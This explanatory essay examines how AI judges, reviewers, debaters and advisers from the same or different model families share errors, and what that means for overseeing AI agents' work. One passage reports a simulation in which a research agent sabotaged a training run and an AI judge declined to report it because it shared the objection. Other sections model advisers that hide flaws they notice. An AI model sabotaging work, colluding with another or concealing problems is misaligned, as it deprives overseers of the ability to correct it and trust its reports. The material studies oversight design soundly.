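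| Graded model | Truly right | Same wrong answer as the judge | Right where the judge is wrong | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 50 | 12 | 2 | 60 |
| Equally good, similar errors | 80 | 9 | 8 | 81 |
| Equally good, independent errors | 80 | 1 | 16 | 65 |
| Stronger | 95 | 3 | 16 | 82 |

The two equally good models get very different scores only because one shares the judge's mistakes. The weaker model's score is inflated by 10 points because it makes many of the judge's mistakes and is rarely right where the judge is wrong. Kim and colleagues found that, in practice, a model acting as judge overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself.

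The stronger model is right on 95 questions but loses 13 points, so the judge scores it only one point above a model that is right on 80. Anyone who uses an older or cheaper model to oversee a newer one would therefore miss most of the improvement. Real judges are less strict than this one because a well-argued answer can persuade them, which may help good and bad answers alike.

A mixed panel can reduce affinity bias if its members make different mistakes, because a model that resembles one judge will then resemble the others less. Verga and colleagues found some evidence of this when they measured how far each judge's scores for different models strayed from human scores. The panel's deviations varied least, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone. But a panel can't remove a bias that all its members share, such as a misconception that leads every judge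 to reward a model that repeats it.

### Models that teach other models

Similarity between models also matters when one model labels the data that another trains on. In the weak-to-strong experiments described earlier, a larger student trained on a smaller teacher's answers gained more on tasks where the two were less similar. Goel and colleagues explain this by complementary knowledge. A teacher can pass on something new if it is right on questions the student gets wrong, but if it knows only what the student already knows, its labels can do little more than show the student what the task is.

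The students did learn from their teachers to answer some questions that a copy of the student trained on correct answers got wrong. Researchers have usually treated that copy's performance as the upper limit for the student. Goel and colleagues argue that the limit is higher, because a student that answered correctly whenever either the copy or the teacher did would outperform the copy.

The size of the effect is uncertain because similarity accounts for about 72% of the variation in gains, but only about 12% of the variation that remains after controlling for the accuracy gap between student and teacher. A teacher that differs from the student also makes different mistakes, and the student copies some of them.

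If a developer trains a model to give answers that a judge scores highly, and the judge has affinity bias, the model is rewarded for sharing the judge's mistakes as well as for being right. Over many rounds it could come to resemble the judge, which would then catch fewer of its errors. Goel and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from the way their judges scored. A developer could check for it by measuring, before and after training, how often the judge and the model give the same wrong answer on questions with known answers.

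## A second model as reviewer or debater

When models vote on one answer, the majority can overrule the only model that noticed a problem. If each model instead lists the flaws it finds, an engineer can check every one in the code, including those that only one model reported.

Suppose again that the code contains 20 flaws and two models each find 12. The table shows how many flaws she learns about from the two lists together.

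| Flaws on both lists | Flaws found in total | Flaws both models miss |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (identical lists) | 12 | 8 |
| 8 | 16 | 4 |
| about 7 (independent errors) | about 17 | about 3 |
| 4 (least possible overlap) | 20 | 0 |

With an overlap of 8, the lists share two thirds of their flaws, and the second model adds four new ones. If she kept only the flaws that both models reported, she would have 8 instead of 16. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) describes a code-review system in which requiring two model families to agree lowered the error rate but also reduced the yield from 8 to 6. Kwon calls this an anecdote rather than a result.

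Combining the lists also combines their false alarms. If each list has ten false alarms, she may have to check 20 of them to find 16 real flaws.

She could also ask the same model twice. Suppose a model never notices a tenth of the flaws and has a 30% chance of missing each of the others in each review. It misses 37% of all flaws after one review, 18% after two and about 10% after five, and further reviews can't take it below 10%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for repeated checks that share a blind spot. It suggests running the reviewer twice on known errors made by the model that wrote the work. If the two results are nearly independent, more reviews are a cheap way to catch errors. Otherwise, it recommends changing the model family, the kind of input or the source of evidence.

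A model may be especially poor at reviewing its own work. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. They accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each reviewer was and how easily each model's errors were accepted.

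### A different reviewer or a better one?

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared a second review by the same model with a review by another developer's model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then planted five errors in each, 150 in all, such as wrong facts, contradictions and missing functions. Claude, two Google models and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 looked for the errors in 900 review sessions, and a program matched their findings to the planted errors.

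Claude found 56 of the 150 errors when it reviewed its own work in a fresh session, without seeing the conversation in which it had written the piece. GPT-5.4 found 64. Both models found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two fresh reviews by Claude together found 64 (42.7%). The 14-point difference is unlikely to be chance (95% interval 6.7 to 22.0 points).

However, GPT-5.4 found as many errors in one review as Claude did in two. So Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews, leaving out one piece because a session on it had failed.

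| Two reviews | All 30 pieces | The 29 pieces without a failed session |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 42.7% | |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 56.7% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | | 52.4% |

The mixed pair's lead of 4.1 points over two GPT-5.4 reviews could easily be due to chance (interval −2.1 to 10.3). The experiment also can't show whether GPT-5.4 helped because it differs from Claude, because it is a better reviewer, or both.

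Claude and GPT-5.4 also tended to miss the same errors. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 54 of the planted errors, and together they would have found about 64%. They both missed 65, a phi of about 0.31. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, added as a third reviewer, found only two more errors.

The outside reviewer's advantage may not apply to code. Song scored each reviewer with F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were correct. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored about 41 to 42 and Claude 24.5. On code, Claude scored 40.7 and GPT-5.4 37.2, or 29.8 when it saw the code without the original request. Song did not test these differences for significance. Overall, Google's smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored below Claude's fresh reviews, so a weak model from another company may be a worse reviewer than the model that wrote the work.

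At most about a third of any reviewer's findings matched a planted error, although some of the rest may have been real flaws. Song attributed 9.4% of the outside models' false alarms to gaps in the reviewer's own knowledge, mostly claims that a real tool or feature did not exist. A reviewer from a second model family can therefore add new mistakes as well as find new errors.

Song is the sole author, and problems with the records weaken the evidence. Song excluded 14 failed sessions with outside models. Song also excluded one run of reviews by Claude in its original conversation, because 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. That run was not part of the main comparison, but Song has no raw output for any of Claude's reviews and so can't verify the 42.7%.

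The matching program may also have undercounted the errors Claude found. It compares the wording of each finding with a Korean description of the error, and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main run were in English. Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, so the result depends considerably on which runs Song pairs. But every mixed pair found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, while every pair of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. On an existing benchmark of other models' errors, a mixed pair found only 0.5 points more than two reviews by one model, a difference chance could easily explain.

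The planted errors may also make Claude look like a better reviewer of its own work than it is, because Claude inserted them on purpose. The engineer wants to catch the mistakes an agent makes without noticing, and *Verification Mirage* suggests that the same model is more likely to accept those.

Small review experiments can easily produce misleading results. In one of Kwon's comparisons, a system with two rounds of review found the planted defect in 22 of 24 trials, and a system with one round found it in 14. The difference looked statistically significant (p = 0.017), but the 24 trials were three repeats on each of eight pieces of code. When Kwon counted the eight pieces as the sample, p rose to 0.0625. Song's main tests avoid this mistake by treating the 30 pieces of work as the sample. Two of Kwon's systems also found different numbers of defects in the first round, 15 and 20, despite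 having identical prompts for that round.

### An auditor from another family

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, directly tested whether a checker from another family shares fewer errors. They gave models 300 real claims with passages of evidence. A single model, the judge, decided whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was insufficient, or was conflicting.

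A second stage could then replace the judge's verdict. Two models proposed quotations for or against the claim, and an auditor read each quotation without knowing what the proposer thought it showed. A program derived a verdict from the quotations on which the auditor and proposer agreed. If the program could not reach a verdict, the judge's verdict stood.

The researchers used Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B as judge and proposer, and compared two auditors. They expected Google's Gemma 4 31B to share fewer of the judge's errors than another copy of Qwen would, but it did not. Among the claims that the judge got wrong and the second stage decided, the verdict was still wrong on 24 of 52 with the Qwen auditor and on 32 of 59 with the Gemma auditor. The difference could be chance, but it does not support the idea that using an auditor from a different model family makes the check more independent.

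When the models worked alone as judges, Qwen 27B and Gemma had an error consistency of 0.78, the highest of any pair of different models in the study. The figure for Qwen 27B and the smaller Qwen 9B was only 0.52. Qwen 27B and Gemma were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

Some of these shared errors come from reading claims strictly. One claim named two men and said a court had jailed them for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men, so Qwen 27B and Gemma both called it insufficient. Qwen 9B accepted the claim, as the human annotators had. The prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim, so the larger models' answer is defensible. Their shared errors may reflect how they read the instructions as well as what they know.

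The researchers tried six combinations in all, and the second stage improved the judge's accuracy in each.

| Judge | Auditor | Error consistency between second stage and judge | Judge alone | With second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B | Qwen 9B | 0.34 | 52.0% | 62.0% |
| Qwen 27B | Qwen 27B | 0.43 | 52.0% | 58.7% |
| Qwen 27B | Gemma, with Nvidia's Nemotron as one proposer | 0.49 | 52.0% | 58.7% |
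| Qwen 27B | Gemma | 0.54 | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| Qwen 9B | Qwen 27B | 0.56 | 62.0% | 65.7% |
| Qwen 9B | Qwen 9B | 0.65 | 62.0% | 65.0% |

Pavlíček and colleagues conclude that the second stage contributed more when its errors differed more from the judge's. The combination with the lowest error consistency gained the most (10 points), and the one with the highest gained the least (3 points). This is weak evidence, because the judges also differed. Qwen 9B started 10 points ahead, which left less room to improve. Of the four combinations with Qwen 27B as judge, only the one with the Qwen 9B auditor stands out, and the other three gained about the same.

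The most helpful difference between the models seems to have been how readily they gave a verdict. Qwen 27B called the evidence insufficient on 151 claims and Qwen 9B on only 93, so the smaller model supplied verdicts where the larger one had given none. Even then, the best combination with Qwen 27B as judge only matched Qwen 9B alone. A majority vote over five Qwen 9B runs, with the evidence in a different order each time, scored 65.3%, about the same as adding an auditor. On this task, choosing the right first model mattered more than adding a check from another family.

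### A different model or different evidence

Song's reviewers checked the same pieces of work, and Pavlíček and colleagues' models read the same passages. If the evidence is wrong, models from different families may read it correctly and still reach the same false conclusion. An overseer can also diversify the sources by giving each model different evidence to read.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, used simulated computer systems to compare the two kinds of diversity. An agent proposed an action, such as restarting a job or changing who can access a system, and the action had to pass two checks. In many of the 2,880 scenarios, the agent had read outdated records.

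One check always used Alibaba's small model Qwen3-4B, which read records from the same source as the agent. The other check used either the same model or Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, and read either the same source or an independent copy of the system's state. The table shows how often both checks approved an unsafe action.

| Situation | Same model, same source | New model, same source | Same model, new source | New model, new source |
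|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fault types | 74.2% | 62.9% | 33.3% | 22.9% |
| Only the shared source out of date | 91.5% | 81.7% | 9.8% | 7.3% |
| All sources degraded | 87.4% | 75.3% | 80.5% | 41.4% |

Changing only the model lowered unsafe approvals by 11.3 points, and changing only the source of its information lowered them by 40.9. Suppose an agent needs approval to change a database's layout. Someone has revoked the approval, but the shared records still show it. Any model that reads those records correctly will approve the change, whoever trained it.

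Zheng and colleagues checked this explanation by replacing the language models with simple programs whose mistakes were independent by design. When two different programs shared a source, they approved 65.9% of unsafe actions, about as many as the language models did. With an independent source, they approved 22.8%. Independent reviewers are therefore of limited use if they read the same faulty records.

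When all sources were degraded, giving Qwen an independent source lowered unsafe approvals only from 87.4% to 80.5%, because that source was out of date too. Giving Phi-4-mini the independent source instead lowered them to 41.4%, but it may have achieved this partly by rejecting almost everything. Across all fault types, Phi-4-mini rejected 62.8% of safe actions when it read that source. The agent safely completed only 27.5% of tasks with Phi-4-mini and the independent source, compared with 45.3% with Qwen and the same source.

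The independent source was also more reliable than the shared one in most of the simulated faults. In a single check, Qwen approved 75.0% of unsafe actions when it read the shared source and 37.3% when it read the independent one. Most of the gain therefore came from better evidence, and requiring two checks to agree added only about four percentage points. The result supports finding a source that fails separately from the first, but the gain depends on how often each source fails.

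A reviewer also has to understand the new evidence. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison on questions about financial tables, Qwen approved 17% of wrong answers after reading a corrupted table and 20% after reading the correct one. Phi-4-mini rejected every answer. Both models are much smaller than those the engineer would probably use, so stronger reviewers might make better use of an independent source.

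If the engineer's three advisers all read the agent's own summary of its change, they may all approve a flaw that the summary leaves out. She could give one adviser the code and another the results of tests that the agent did not write or run. In a separate experiment on a real database, Zheng and colleagues found that a database rule that checked the full safety condition at the time of each change prevented every unsafe change in 216 trials. When the data changed between the models' check and the action, every method that relied only on models made the same 12 unsafe changes. If a program can check the whole condition, the engineer probably doesn't need a model to check it as well.

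### How a shared mistake survives discussion

Models can also review one another by debating. In the usual format, several models answer a question separately, read one another's answers and revise their own. After a few rounds, the majority answer becomes the final one. One model may point out an error that another missed, but the discussion can also lead all the models to the same error.

Estornell and Liu (2024) show mathematically, in *Multi-LLM Debate*, that when models have similar abilities or give similar answers, debate can settle on the majority opinion. If that opinion comes from a misconception the models share, perhaps because they learned from the same text, the debate is likely to end there too. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) summarises their findings as showing that a minority tends to conform whether or not the majority is right.

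A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question an 80% chance of being correct, and two other models both give the wrong answer. The model treats each of them as right 70% of the time. If it also treats them as independent witnesses, the chance it gives to its own answer falls to:

0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7) = 42%

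The model then switches to the wrong answer. But if the other two always err together, their agreement should count as only one opinion. That gives 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%, so the model would keep the right answer.

A vote without discussion would also have been wrong, but the engineer would have had a two-to-one split as a warning. After the discussion, all three models agree.

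*Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) argues that a leading question pushes a model towards one interpretation, and that debate can then amplify the error instead of correcting it. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, which models debate with methods from physics, predicts that a group develops a collective bias once its members' tendency to conform passes a threshold. The threshold depends on the models' initial bias and on how random their answers are.

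Estornell and Liu's result concerns similar models, so debaters from different families may resist shared mistakes better, provided they start with different answers.

### Debates between families

Debating teams made up of different models seem better at correcting one another than teams of identical models. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran debates among 23 open models from eleven developers on arithmetic, school mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. When the majority was wrong in the first round, mixed teams reached the right answer 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. Part of this advantage may come from differences in ability, because two weak models in a mixed team can outvote a strong one, and that kind of wrong majority is probably easier to overturn.

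But mixed teams did no better by debating than by simply voting. Ferreira and colleagues had 80 teams of three different models debate for three rounds, which produced nine answers per debate, and compared each debate with a majority vote of nine separate answers from the same three models. The debates were right 88.4% of the time and the votes 89.4%, a small but statistically significant difference. Accuracy depended on the members' capability rather than their diversity.

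Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange. Across ten mixed teams, accuracy was 84.6% before discussion, rose to 87.2% after one exchange, and stayed flat in later rounds. In teams of identical models, a debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as the equivalent vote because each model had to reread the others' answers.

Some earlier comparisons may have been unfair to debate. Ferreira and colleagues found that long transcripts could exceed the amount of text a model can read at once, without any error message. After they fixed this, debate went from trailing repeated sampling by 1.8 points to tying with it. Their models also changed wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse. *Talk Isn’t Always Cheap* found the opposite, even in some groups where stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. Whether discussion spreads errors therefore seems to depend on the models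 and the task.

*Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) makes the strongest case for mixing model families. It argues that debate among copies of one model often fails to beat simpler methods, and that mixing models consistently improves debate. This is compatible with Ferreira and colleagues' finding, because debate among mixed models can beat debate among copies and still lose to a vote among the same mixed models.

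Other studies give a less clear advantage to mixing:

- *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) tested teams of three small models. Mixed teams occasionally beat the best team of identical models, but most scored between the best and the worst.
- *WISE* (2025) tested visual puzzles. Debate among copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely matched a larger mixed debate that combined GPT-4o with models from Alibaba, Google, Meta and Microsoft.
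- *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) let two models exchange feedback once. They beat their own separate answers in 19 of 21 settings, by 7.05% on average.

The cultural-alignment result is encouraging, but its baseline is one answer from each model. Ferreira and colleagues found that debate among copies of one model also beat a single answer, by 3 to 7 points on the tasks with room to improve, but most of that gain disappeared when they compared debate with a vote of nine answers. The cultural study would need a similar comparison to show that the discussion itself helped.

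Training may matter more than the mix of models. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) tested teams drawn from two generations of Qwen, with and without training for debate. A mixed team not trained for debate was right 52.4% of the time after debate, and every mixed team that included debate-trained models did better. The highest score, 56.9%, came from a team whose members shared one base model but had different training.

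If the engineer lets her advisers discuss their lists of flaws, one exchange is probably enough. She should keep the original lists in case the advisers drop a flaw that only one of them found.

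## Mixed families as advisers to a human overseer

The engineer can check a reviewer's list of flaws against the code. If an adviser tells her only that a change is safe, she has nothing to check and must decide how much to trust that judgment. Her advisers may also have an interest in the answer.

People often say that consulting several models gives them independent perspectives. This could mean that the models make different errors, draw on different information, or have different interests. A model's interest here means the outcome towards which its training, instructions or developer's incentives push its advice. A panel can have any one of these differences without the other two.

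| What differs | Example | Flaws the panel can catch | Flaws that still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | Three model families read the agent's own summary, and all three vendors gain if she approves | One that some of the models fail to recognise in the summary | One that the summary leaves out, or that all three notice and don't mention |
| Information | Copies of one model read the code, the test results and the server logs | One that shows up in only one of these sources | One that this model doesn't recognise anywhere |
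| Interests | Two copies of one model read the same code, one with instructions to argue for approval and the other against | One that the advocate notices and leaves out | One that the model doesn't recognise |

Zheng and colleagues' simulations showed that a new model helps little if it reads the same faulty records. A reviewer that understands what it sees can also fail as a check if it has the wrong interests. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes an Anthropic simulation in which a research agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed. An AI judge reviewed the record and declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. DeBardeleben argues that a reviewer needs a different task or independent information, and sometimes a different model. The strongest separation, in DeBardeleben's view, combines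 a different model, different information and separate authority to approve.

### What an interested adviser will reveal

Economists have long studied advisers who have a stake in the decision, mostly with lobbyists, lawyers and companies in mind. In many of their models, an adviser can hide evidence but can't fake it. This assumption fits code review fairly well, because an engineer can usually confirm a specific flaw once someone points it out.

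In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that competition between interested parties, commonly believed to bring out all the relevant facts, may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is sophisticated and knows what the parties could know and what they want. She can then treat silence as bad news. Suppose a vendor has a test score from 1 to 10 and can show it or hide it. A vendor with a 10 shows it, so a hidden score is at most 9. A vendor with a 9 then gains by showing it too, and so on down to the lowest score.

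If the decision-maker is less sophisticated or less well informed, competition is not generally enough to bring out the facts, though it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica, in *Competition in Persuasion* (2011; final version 2017), summarise the main result as follows. If, whatever the facts are, some party wants them known, the only equilibrium is full disclosure. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies that no party gains by changing alone.) The decision-maker therefore learns a fact if some adviser both knows it and gains by revealing it.

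Suppose an engineer uses AI advisers to help decide whether to approve code changes. Of these changes, 10% contain a serious flaw, and each adviser that reads the code has a 20% chance of missing it. An adviser that gains when a change is approved stays silent even if it notices the flaw, while one that gains when a change is rejected reports any flaw it notices. The engineer can quickly check any reported flaw, so false alarms do no harm.

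| Advisers | Chance that nobody reports a flaw that exists | Chance that the change is flawed, if nobody reports one |
|---|---|---|
| One or more that gain from approval | 100% | 10% |
| One opponent | 20% | 2.2% |
| Two opponents, independent errors | 4% | 0.4% |
| Two opponents, phi of 0.5 | 12% | 1.3% |
| Two opponents that always err together | 20% | 2.2% |

Adding the first opponent helps most, because it removes concealment. The value of the second depends on how much its errors overlap with the first's. If their errors are independent, the second catches four fifths of the flaws that the first misses, but with a phi of 0.5 it catches only two fifths. Making the two advisers argue harder against approval would not close that gap, since neither can report a flaw that it hasn't noticed.

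The engineer can't treat silence as bad news here, the way she could with the test score. An adviser that gains from approval can prove that a flaw exists, but it can rarely prove that there is none, so it stays silent whether or not there is a flaw.

Opposed interests can make a second adviser useful even if both advisers observe the same evidence, when the second would otherwise add nothing. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite work by Battaglini on claims that advisers can make without penalty and the listener can't check. In that setting, with two advisers and a question that has several dimensions, an equilibrium usually exists in which the decision-maker learns everything.

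### When a second adviser makes the first one quieter

The calculation above assumes that adding an adviser doesn't change what the others disclose. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, work out when this assumption holds. In their model, each adviser may have learned something, and an adviser that has can show its evidence or pretend to have none. The advisers' evidence is independent given the true state. Each adviser wants the decision-maker's belief to be as high, or as low, as possible.

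A numerical example shows how such an adviser behaves. Suppose the engineer starts out thinking that a change has a 50% chance of being safe. An adviser that gains from approval has an 80% chance of having learned something. If it has, its own estimate that the change is safe is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It shows its evidence if its estimate is above some threshold t and hides it otherwise. The engineer's belief after silence averages over the two reasons for it:

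belief after silence = (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × t × t/2) / (0.2 + 0.8 × t)

The first term in the numerator covers an adviser that learned nothing, and the second covers one that is hiding an estimate below t. Such estimates average t/2. At the threshold, the adviser is indifferent between showing its estimate and staying silent, so t equals the engineer's belief after silence. Solving gives t = 0.31, so the adviser hides 31% of what it learns. The engineer can't tell whether a silent adviser is hiding an estimate or has none.

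If advisers lose nothing by showing or hiding evidence, adding a second adviser does not change this threshold. The first adviser's best strategy is still to leave the engineer with the most favourable belief it can, whatever the second adviser says. In this case, the engineer always gains from the extra adviser.

This changes if showing evidence has a cost. With a cost of 0.1 on the same scale as the belief, the threshold in the example rises to 0.42, while the engineer's belief after silence is 0.32. An adviser at the threshold therefore thinks the change is safer than the engineer does. It expects a second adviser's evidence to move her belief towards its own estimate on average, so it has less reason to show its own evidence. If the second adviser's evidence settled the question, the first would never show its own. The engineer gains the second adviser's evidence but loses some of the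 first's, and Kartik and colleagues show that she can end up worse off overall, even when the two advisers have opposite interests.

If advisers are instead penalized for hiding evidence, a second adviser makes the first disclose more. With a penalty of 0.1, the threshold in the example falls to 0.22 for a single adviser, and further when a second one joins. In January 2015, for example, the US road-safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. Kartik and colleagues conclude that more sources of information clearly help where there is a duty to disclose, but may backfire where disclosure takes a lot of preparation or reveals trade secrets.

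It is unclear which case describes AI advisers. A strict limit on the length of a report, or training that punishes false alarms, might act like a disclosure cost. If so, adding advisers could make each one report fewer doubts. The theory can't settle whether language models respond to each other's presence in this way, so it would have to be tested.

The assumption of conditional independence is also a problem, because language models' errors are correlated. Kartik and colleagues say that a general analysis of correlated evidence appears intractable. They cite results for the opposite extreme, where all the informed advisers hold identical evidence and an extra adviser can change what the others disclose even if disclosure is free. One study found that extra advisers can harm the decision-maker, but not if the advisers simply want her belief to be as high or as low as possible. Another,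 with a disclosure cost, found that she sometimes does better by barring one of two opposed advisers. Real models fall between these extremes, so neither set of results applies to them directly.

### Competition helps if each adviser can expose the others

Gentzkow and Kamenica study advisers that choose which evidence to produce, such as which trials to run, and can't hide the results. In their example, two drug companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient, and each company decides whether to let patients find out if its drug works well for them. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy a drug only if it is more likely than not to work well.

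If neither company reveals anything, each sells to 25% of patients. If only one reveals, its share falls to 20% and its rival's rises to 40%. If both reveal, each sells to 34%. Each company does better by revealing nothing, whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing. If the companies had colluded to maximise their joint sales, both would have revealed, so competition leaves patients less informed here.

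The result reverses if each company can also test its rival's drug, because each then gains by exposing the other, and full disclosure is an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica generalise this to the condition that each adviser can, on its own and whatever the others are doing, bring about any more informative outcome that the group could produce. If this condition holds, competition never reveals less than collusion would, whatever the advisers want, but if it fails, collusion would reveal more for some adviser interests.

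Whether the condition holds depends on how the advisers' evidence is correlated. If two advisers run separate tests, neither can reproduce the other's result, so neither can supply evidence that the other leaves out. In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) let each adviser produce evidence correlated in any way with the others' evidence, and find that greater competition then tends to increase disclosure. In *On Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Senders*, Li and Norman (2018) give an example in which advisers can produce only conditionally independent evidence, and adding an adviser leaves the decision-maker less informed.

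The phrase "independent perspectives" covers two goals that can conflict. The engineer wants advisers whose evidence is unlikely to be wrong in the same way, but she also wants each adviser to be able to expose what another leaves out. If only one adviser can see the server logs, no other adviser can report a warning it omits. She can ease the trade-off by letting two advisers with opposed interests see every source, and choosing them from families that tend to misread different things.

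Correlated evidence doesn't always have the same effect. *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021) studies two competing senders with positively correlated quality and finds that strong correlation leads to more disclosure if people's prior estimates of the two differ widely. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) covers a case closer to a panel with separate sources, in which each sender observes a different part of the facts.

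Full opposition between advisers does not guarantee full disclosure either. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) studies advisers for whom one's gain is always another's loss. Full disclosure is always an equilibrium, but advisers disclose everything in every equilibrium only if a technical condition holds. That condition fails whenever there are more possible states of the world than actions, so it fails for the engineer, who can only approve or reject a change that could be flawed in many ways.

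These results also assume that advisers can produce evidence without effort or expense and that the decision-maker can absorb all of it, so the worst an adviser can do is say nothing. An AI adviser can do worse by burying one real warning under fifty trivial ones. Gentzkow and Kamenica also note that advisers who speak in turn may each stay quiet for fear of prompting the others to reveal more.

### Can competing AI advisers stand in for an aligned one?

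Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of theory to AI in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. They find that a person who consults several misaligned models can do as well as she would with one perfectly aligned model, if her objectives are close to a weighted average of the models' objectives.

They give the example of a doctor who consults several medical models, each biased toward one company's drugs. Suppose there are three companies, each favored by one model, and the value each model assigns to a drug is the patient's health plus a bonus of 0.3 if its own company makes the drug. The average of the three values is health plus 0.1 for every drug, so it ranks the drugs exactly as the doctor does.

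Suppose that in some equilibrium the doctor does worse than she would with a perfectly aligned model. Any of the three models could switch to the advice the aligned model would give, and she would follow it and do better. Her interests are the average of the models' interests, so at least one model would gain too. That model would have a reason to switch, so the situation is not an equilibrium.

If the average matches her interests to within an error of ε, she does at most 2ε worse than she would with an aligned model. Suppose the third company has no model on the market. The best average then adds 0.15 for each of the first two companies' drugs and nothing for the third's. Subtracting a constant leaves an error of 0.075, so she could lose up to 0.15.

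The assumption fails most badly if the advisers share a bias. Suppose the doctor can also prescribe nothing. With all three companies' models on the market, the average then favours any drug over none by 0.1, an error of 0.05 after allowing for a constant. If all three models also share a 0.2 preference for prescribing some drug over none, no weighted average removes it. The error rises from 0.05 to 0.15, and the possible loss from 0.1 to 0.3. The engineer may face the same problem if all her advisers' developers sell coding agents. The advisers may all lean towards approving agents' work, and adding another adviser from such a developer would not help.

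Collina and colleagues prove three versions of the result:

- In one, the doctor consults every model and uses what she learns perfectly. An aligned model would have to be able to show her the best action.
- In another, she follows a simple fixed rule in the conversation and chooses less than perfectly. This version needs an extra assumption about how her own information relates to the models'.
- In the last, she tests all the models in advance and then uses only the best one. This needs no assumption about the information at all.

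The last version is the most practical, because an overseer often chooses one provider after a trial. It also means competition can help her even if she never combines opinions.

The theoretical model assumes that all the AI advisers observe the same information, and it doesn't represent blind spots they might share. The overseer can at best do as well as she would by combining her own information with theirs. If none of the advisers recognises a drug interaction, a perfectly aligned adviser wouldn't either, and the outcome still counts as ideal under the theorem. The "more diverse models" that make the assumption easier to satisfy are models with more diverse interests. Mixing families therefore helps here only if developers want different things or fail to align their models in different ways.

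The experiments tested whether a weighted combination of models can match a person's preferences better than any single model. In one, GPT-4.1 mini scored 1,000 moral scenarios. Its scores under a standard prompt stood in for the person's preferences, and its scores under 100 rewordings of that prompt stood in for the advisers. The best weighted combination had about 52% less squared error than the best single adviser. In a similar test on average human film ratings, the reduction was 71% to 75%.

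Rewording a prompt a hundred times produces variations on one model, so these two tests provide little evidence about model families. A third test compared the survey answers of individual Americans with those of nine language models, and the best combination of models again beat the best single model. The researchers fitted the combination's weights to answers they already had, which an overseer would lack for a new kind of question. On the film ratings, a simple average of the advisers did worse than the best adviser.

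Collina and colleagues also simulated, without human participants, the version in which the user picks one adviser, with five or six advisers and a handful of possible states and actions. The user always did at least as well as the theory guarantees, and adding a second adviser usually gave a clear improvement. Collina and colleagues describe the work as highly stylised, because it assumes that the models reach an equilibrium and that the user draws correct conclusions from their advice.

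### How much agreement is worth

Drawing correct conclusions from several advisers requires knowing how their errors overlap. Suppose an engineer thinks a change is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and asks two advisers that are each right 80% of the time in either case. Both advisers give the same verdict.

| | Independent errors | Phi of 0.5 | Always err together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% | 80% |
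| Both wrong | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| They agree | 68% | 84% | 100% |
| Right, when they agree | 94% | 86% | 80% |

With independent errors, the overseer should be 94% confident in the models' shared verdict, since 64 / (64 + 4) = 0.94. With a phi of 0.5 between their errors, she should be 86% confident. If she assumed independence when phi was 0.5, she would expect 6% of the shared verdicts to be wrong, but 14% would be.

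Before the overseer consults anyone, her odds of reaching the right verdict are 1 to 1, and one adviser raises them to 4 to 1. If a second adviser agrees, it multiplies the odds by 4, to 16 to 1, when its errors are independent of the first's, but only by 1.5, to 6 to 1, when the two sets of errors have a phi of 0.5. If the two advisers disagree, the odds return to 1 to 1 whatever phi is, because the advisers are equally accurate.

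The advisers' interests also affect this calculation because they change which way the advisers err. Suppose both advisers approve every safe change but also approve 40% of unsafe ones. Each is still right 80% of the time. When both approve a change, the probability that it is safe is only 86% if their errors are independent, and 78% if phi on the unsafe changes is 0.5. A rejection from either is always right. An overseer who knows only the average accuracy would trust these advisers' approvals too much and their rejections too little.

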